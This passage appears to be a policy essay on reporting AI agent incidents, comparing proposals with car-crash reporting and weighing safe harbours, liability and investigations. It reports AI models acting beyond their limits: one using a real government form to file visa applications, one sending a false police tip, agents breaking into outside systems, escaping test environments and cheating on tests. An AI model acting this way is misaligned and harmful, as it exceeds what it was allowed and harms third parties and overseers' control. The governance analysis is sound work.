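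| An agent refunds $5,000 although its limit is $200 | No | No | Probably a control incident |
| A stranger's fake invoice tricks an agent into paying | No | No | Not a control incident |

The agencies had events like the third in mind, because their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. But they add that the practices may also apply to deployers, so an online shop that deploys an agent could use the same definition as OpenAI.

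Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) explains that companies can report incidents and near misses to any of the three agencies. The practices also include keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected, analysing the root cause and writing a report afterwards. A competitor could learn a lot from such a report if the company published it.

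That depends on the company, because the whole scheme is voluntary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work. The agencies can therefore receive reports before they have a settled way to send lessons back.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The White House has asked for more than the agencies have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and NVIDIA signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which was made public in late September 2026. According to Fischer and Presta, the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. In October, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

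It made this demand after Anthropic revealed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so it found and used the real form on a State Department website. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic told the government itself. In July, one of Anthropic's models also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a rule requiring immediate disclosure would not have prevented it.

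In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The process could give the government one place to receive warnings. Its designers still have to decide whether to share those warnings with other companies, and if they build the process around national security, they might well keep the useful details secret.

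The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to a promise that developers will tell each other when something goes wrong. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026 and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. If a developer sent an alert the day it discovered a break-in, the others could search their own records for the same behaviour. However, The Next Web reports that the Call sets no deadlines, and that the US government, Google and Meta did not sign it.

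### What car makers must report

Companies that make or operate automated vehicles have faced stricter rules since 2021, when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that requires them to report crashes. The order covers driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, and applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, and makers and operators of driverless cars must report many less serious ones monthly.

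NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets that anyone can download. Each row names the company and records details such as the place, speed, damage and any injuries. No comparable public record exists for AI agents.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA sees all three, but the public sees only a note saying the company had them redacted.

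Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, generally lets the public read its written accounts of crashes, which say which car was moving, what the other driver did and how the two collided. It also publishes its own crash data and the miles its cars have driven, so researchers can calculate crash rates. Tesla had nearly all of its written accounts redacted, including those for the first crashes of its robotaxis in Austin in 2025, so competitors could see that a Tesla had hit something but not how.

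In 2025, Tesla asked a court to keep private some of the crash data that The Washington Post had sued NHTSA to get. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software worked, Reuters reported. Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies across the self-driving industry also treat failure records as a commercial advantage.

Waymo's openness may also be good business. Many of its accounts describe other drivers hitting its stationary cars, which does little harm to its reputation. A company whose agents caused most of their own incidents would have more to lose from publishing the same details. The accounts also reveal little about how Waymo's software makes decisions, so a competitor learns which situations to test but still has to work out how to handle them.

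The crash data has the same weakness as pilots' reports to NASA. NHTSA warns against comparing companies by the number of crashes, partly because some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains.

If lawmakers copied this system for agents, they would have to decide who may redact the written account. Other developers would learn almost nothing from a spreadsheet row that read "agent accessed outside system, no injuries". Regulators could publish a rewritten account that described the failure but left out the company's prompts and customers. This would take more staff than redaction, but the account would be useful to other developers.

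### When a candid report reaches a court

The details that make a report useful to competitors can also help opponents in court. Hoefer points out that a candid report may establish what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. In OpenAI's case, such a report would include the staff's advice in June that a test could continue after an alarm about agents' messages. Another developer could learn from it how to train its staff, but a plaintiff could also use it to argue that OpenAI had been negligent.

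Prosecutors have a harder task under current law. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it's unclear who that would be when an agent acts by itself. An incident report showing that staff saw the danger and carried on might help prosecutors prove intent, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep the report vague.

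But vagueness also carries risks. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243m over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it couldn't find key data from the car, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered it.

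These cases show that a company can't assume its secrets will stay secret, particularly when somebody else has a copy of the logs. They don't prove that reporting candidly is safe. A company that does so and then pays a victim to settle may never appear before a jury, so its loss attracts much less attention.

The existing laws do little to reassure companies that their reports won't be used against them. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but a plaintiff might still get a court to order the developer to hand over its own files. The European Commission's reporting template states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The facts in the report could still help prove wrongdoing.

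### Safe harbours, investigators and a duty to pass on lessons

One way to encourage reporting is to stop courts or regulators from using the reports against the firms that file them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested in 2024 that the law should protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, but punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Aircraft pilots already have a version of this protection, and GovAI proposes starting with trials of it for AI developers.

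An overly generous safe harbour would let a careless company escape responsibility by filing a report. US aviation law avoids this with a narrower rule. In lawsuits for damages, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for agents could keep a company's analysis of its mistakes out of court but leave its logs available to anyone the agents had harmed. This would reassure engineers who want to write frankly, though the company would still face claims over the incident.

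*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends a different kind of safe harbour, one that would protect outside evaluators who test models. It also calls for whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after release. The safe harbour would make it riskier for developers to stay silent about a failure, because more outsiders could discover it without fear of a lawsuit. It wouldn't make developers more willing to report failures themselves.

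GovAI also wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. A legal duty could let investigators examine a developer's safeguards, which OpenAI excluded from the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to carry out such investigations. For now, the federal practices only encourage developers to work with outside auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and want them to use established security firms. Those firms know more about break-ins but probably less about why a model cheats on a test.

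Neither protection nor investigation guarantees that competitors will learn anything. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. It recommends that developers be required to write a plan to fix each failure, that regulators check whether they carry it out, and that the lessons go to other companies. The last requirement would do the most to make private know-how available across the industry. It would also stop developers from free-riding, because all of them would have to contribute.

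Fines alone probably won't produce good reports. California can fine a developer up to $1m for a violation. In the earlier example with invented numbers, disclosure cost the company $2m, so paying the fine would be cheaper even for a company that was certain to be caught. Real companies also care about their reputation and their relations with regulators, but a law that made disclosure less costly might achieve more than one that raised the fine.

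### The case against wider duties

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones. Companies would also interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports hard to compare.

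The worry about receiving too many reports is reasonable, because agents often try to access things they shouldn't. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. An agency that received every log would need a large staff to find anything useful in them. But the current definitions in state law may produce no reports at all. A regulator could require full reports only for incidents above a certain severity and accept short monthly counts of the rest, much as NHTSA distinguishes serious crashes from minor ones.

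Very short deadlines can also backfire. The Forum warns that a company that must explain an incident's cause before it finishes investigating will send an unreliable account. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach supports this warning, because it got the agents' main motive wrong. It was still useful to companies that wanted to check whether the same agents had visited them. Reporting schemes can avoid the problem by asking for the facts first and the explanation later.

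The Forum's most persuasive argument is that reporting laws could discourage companies from sharing information privately. If OpenAI tells Google about a near miss, and the law treats that conversation as proof that OpenAI knew of a reportable event, OpenAI's lawyers will advise against sharing the next one. Lawmakers could prevent this by starting the reporting period only when a company's own staff conclude that an event qualifies, but a company could then delay that conclusion. It would be simpler for the law to state that sharing a warning with another company doesn't by itself create a duty to report.

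Compulsory schemes are also slow to build. Congress passed a law in 2022 that would make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The detailed rule missed its legal deadline, and Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026. A federal law on agents might take as long. Representatives from both parties introduced such a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as unusually quick. Even so, a definition Congress writes now could be out of date by the time anyone has to report under it.

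Reporting duties may also lead companies to stop looking for incidents. A developer that must report what it discovers has a reason not to search its old records, and OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in only because it searched its own. Matias and Zhang similarly say that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve, so that an investigator could later find what the company had chosen not to look for.
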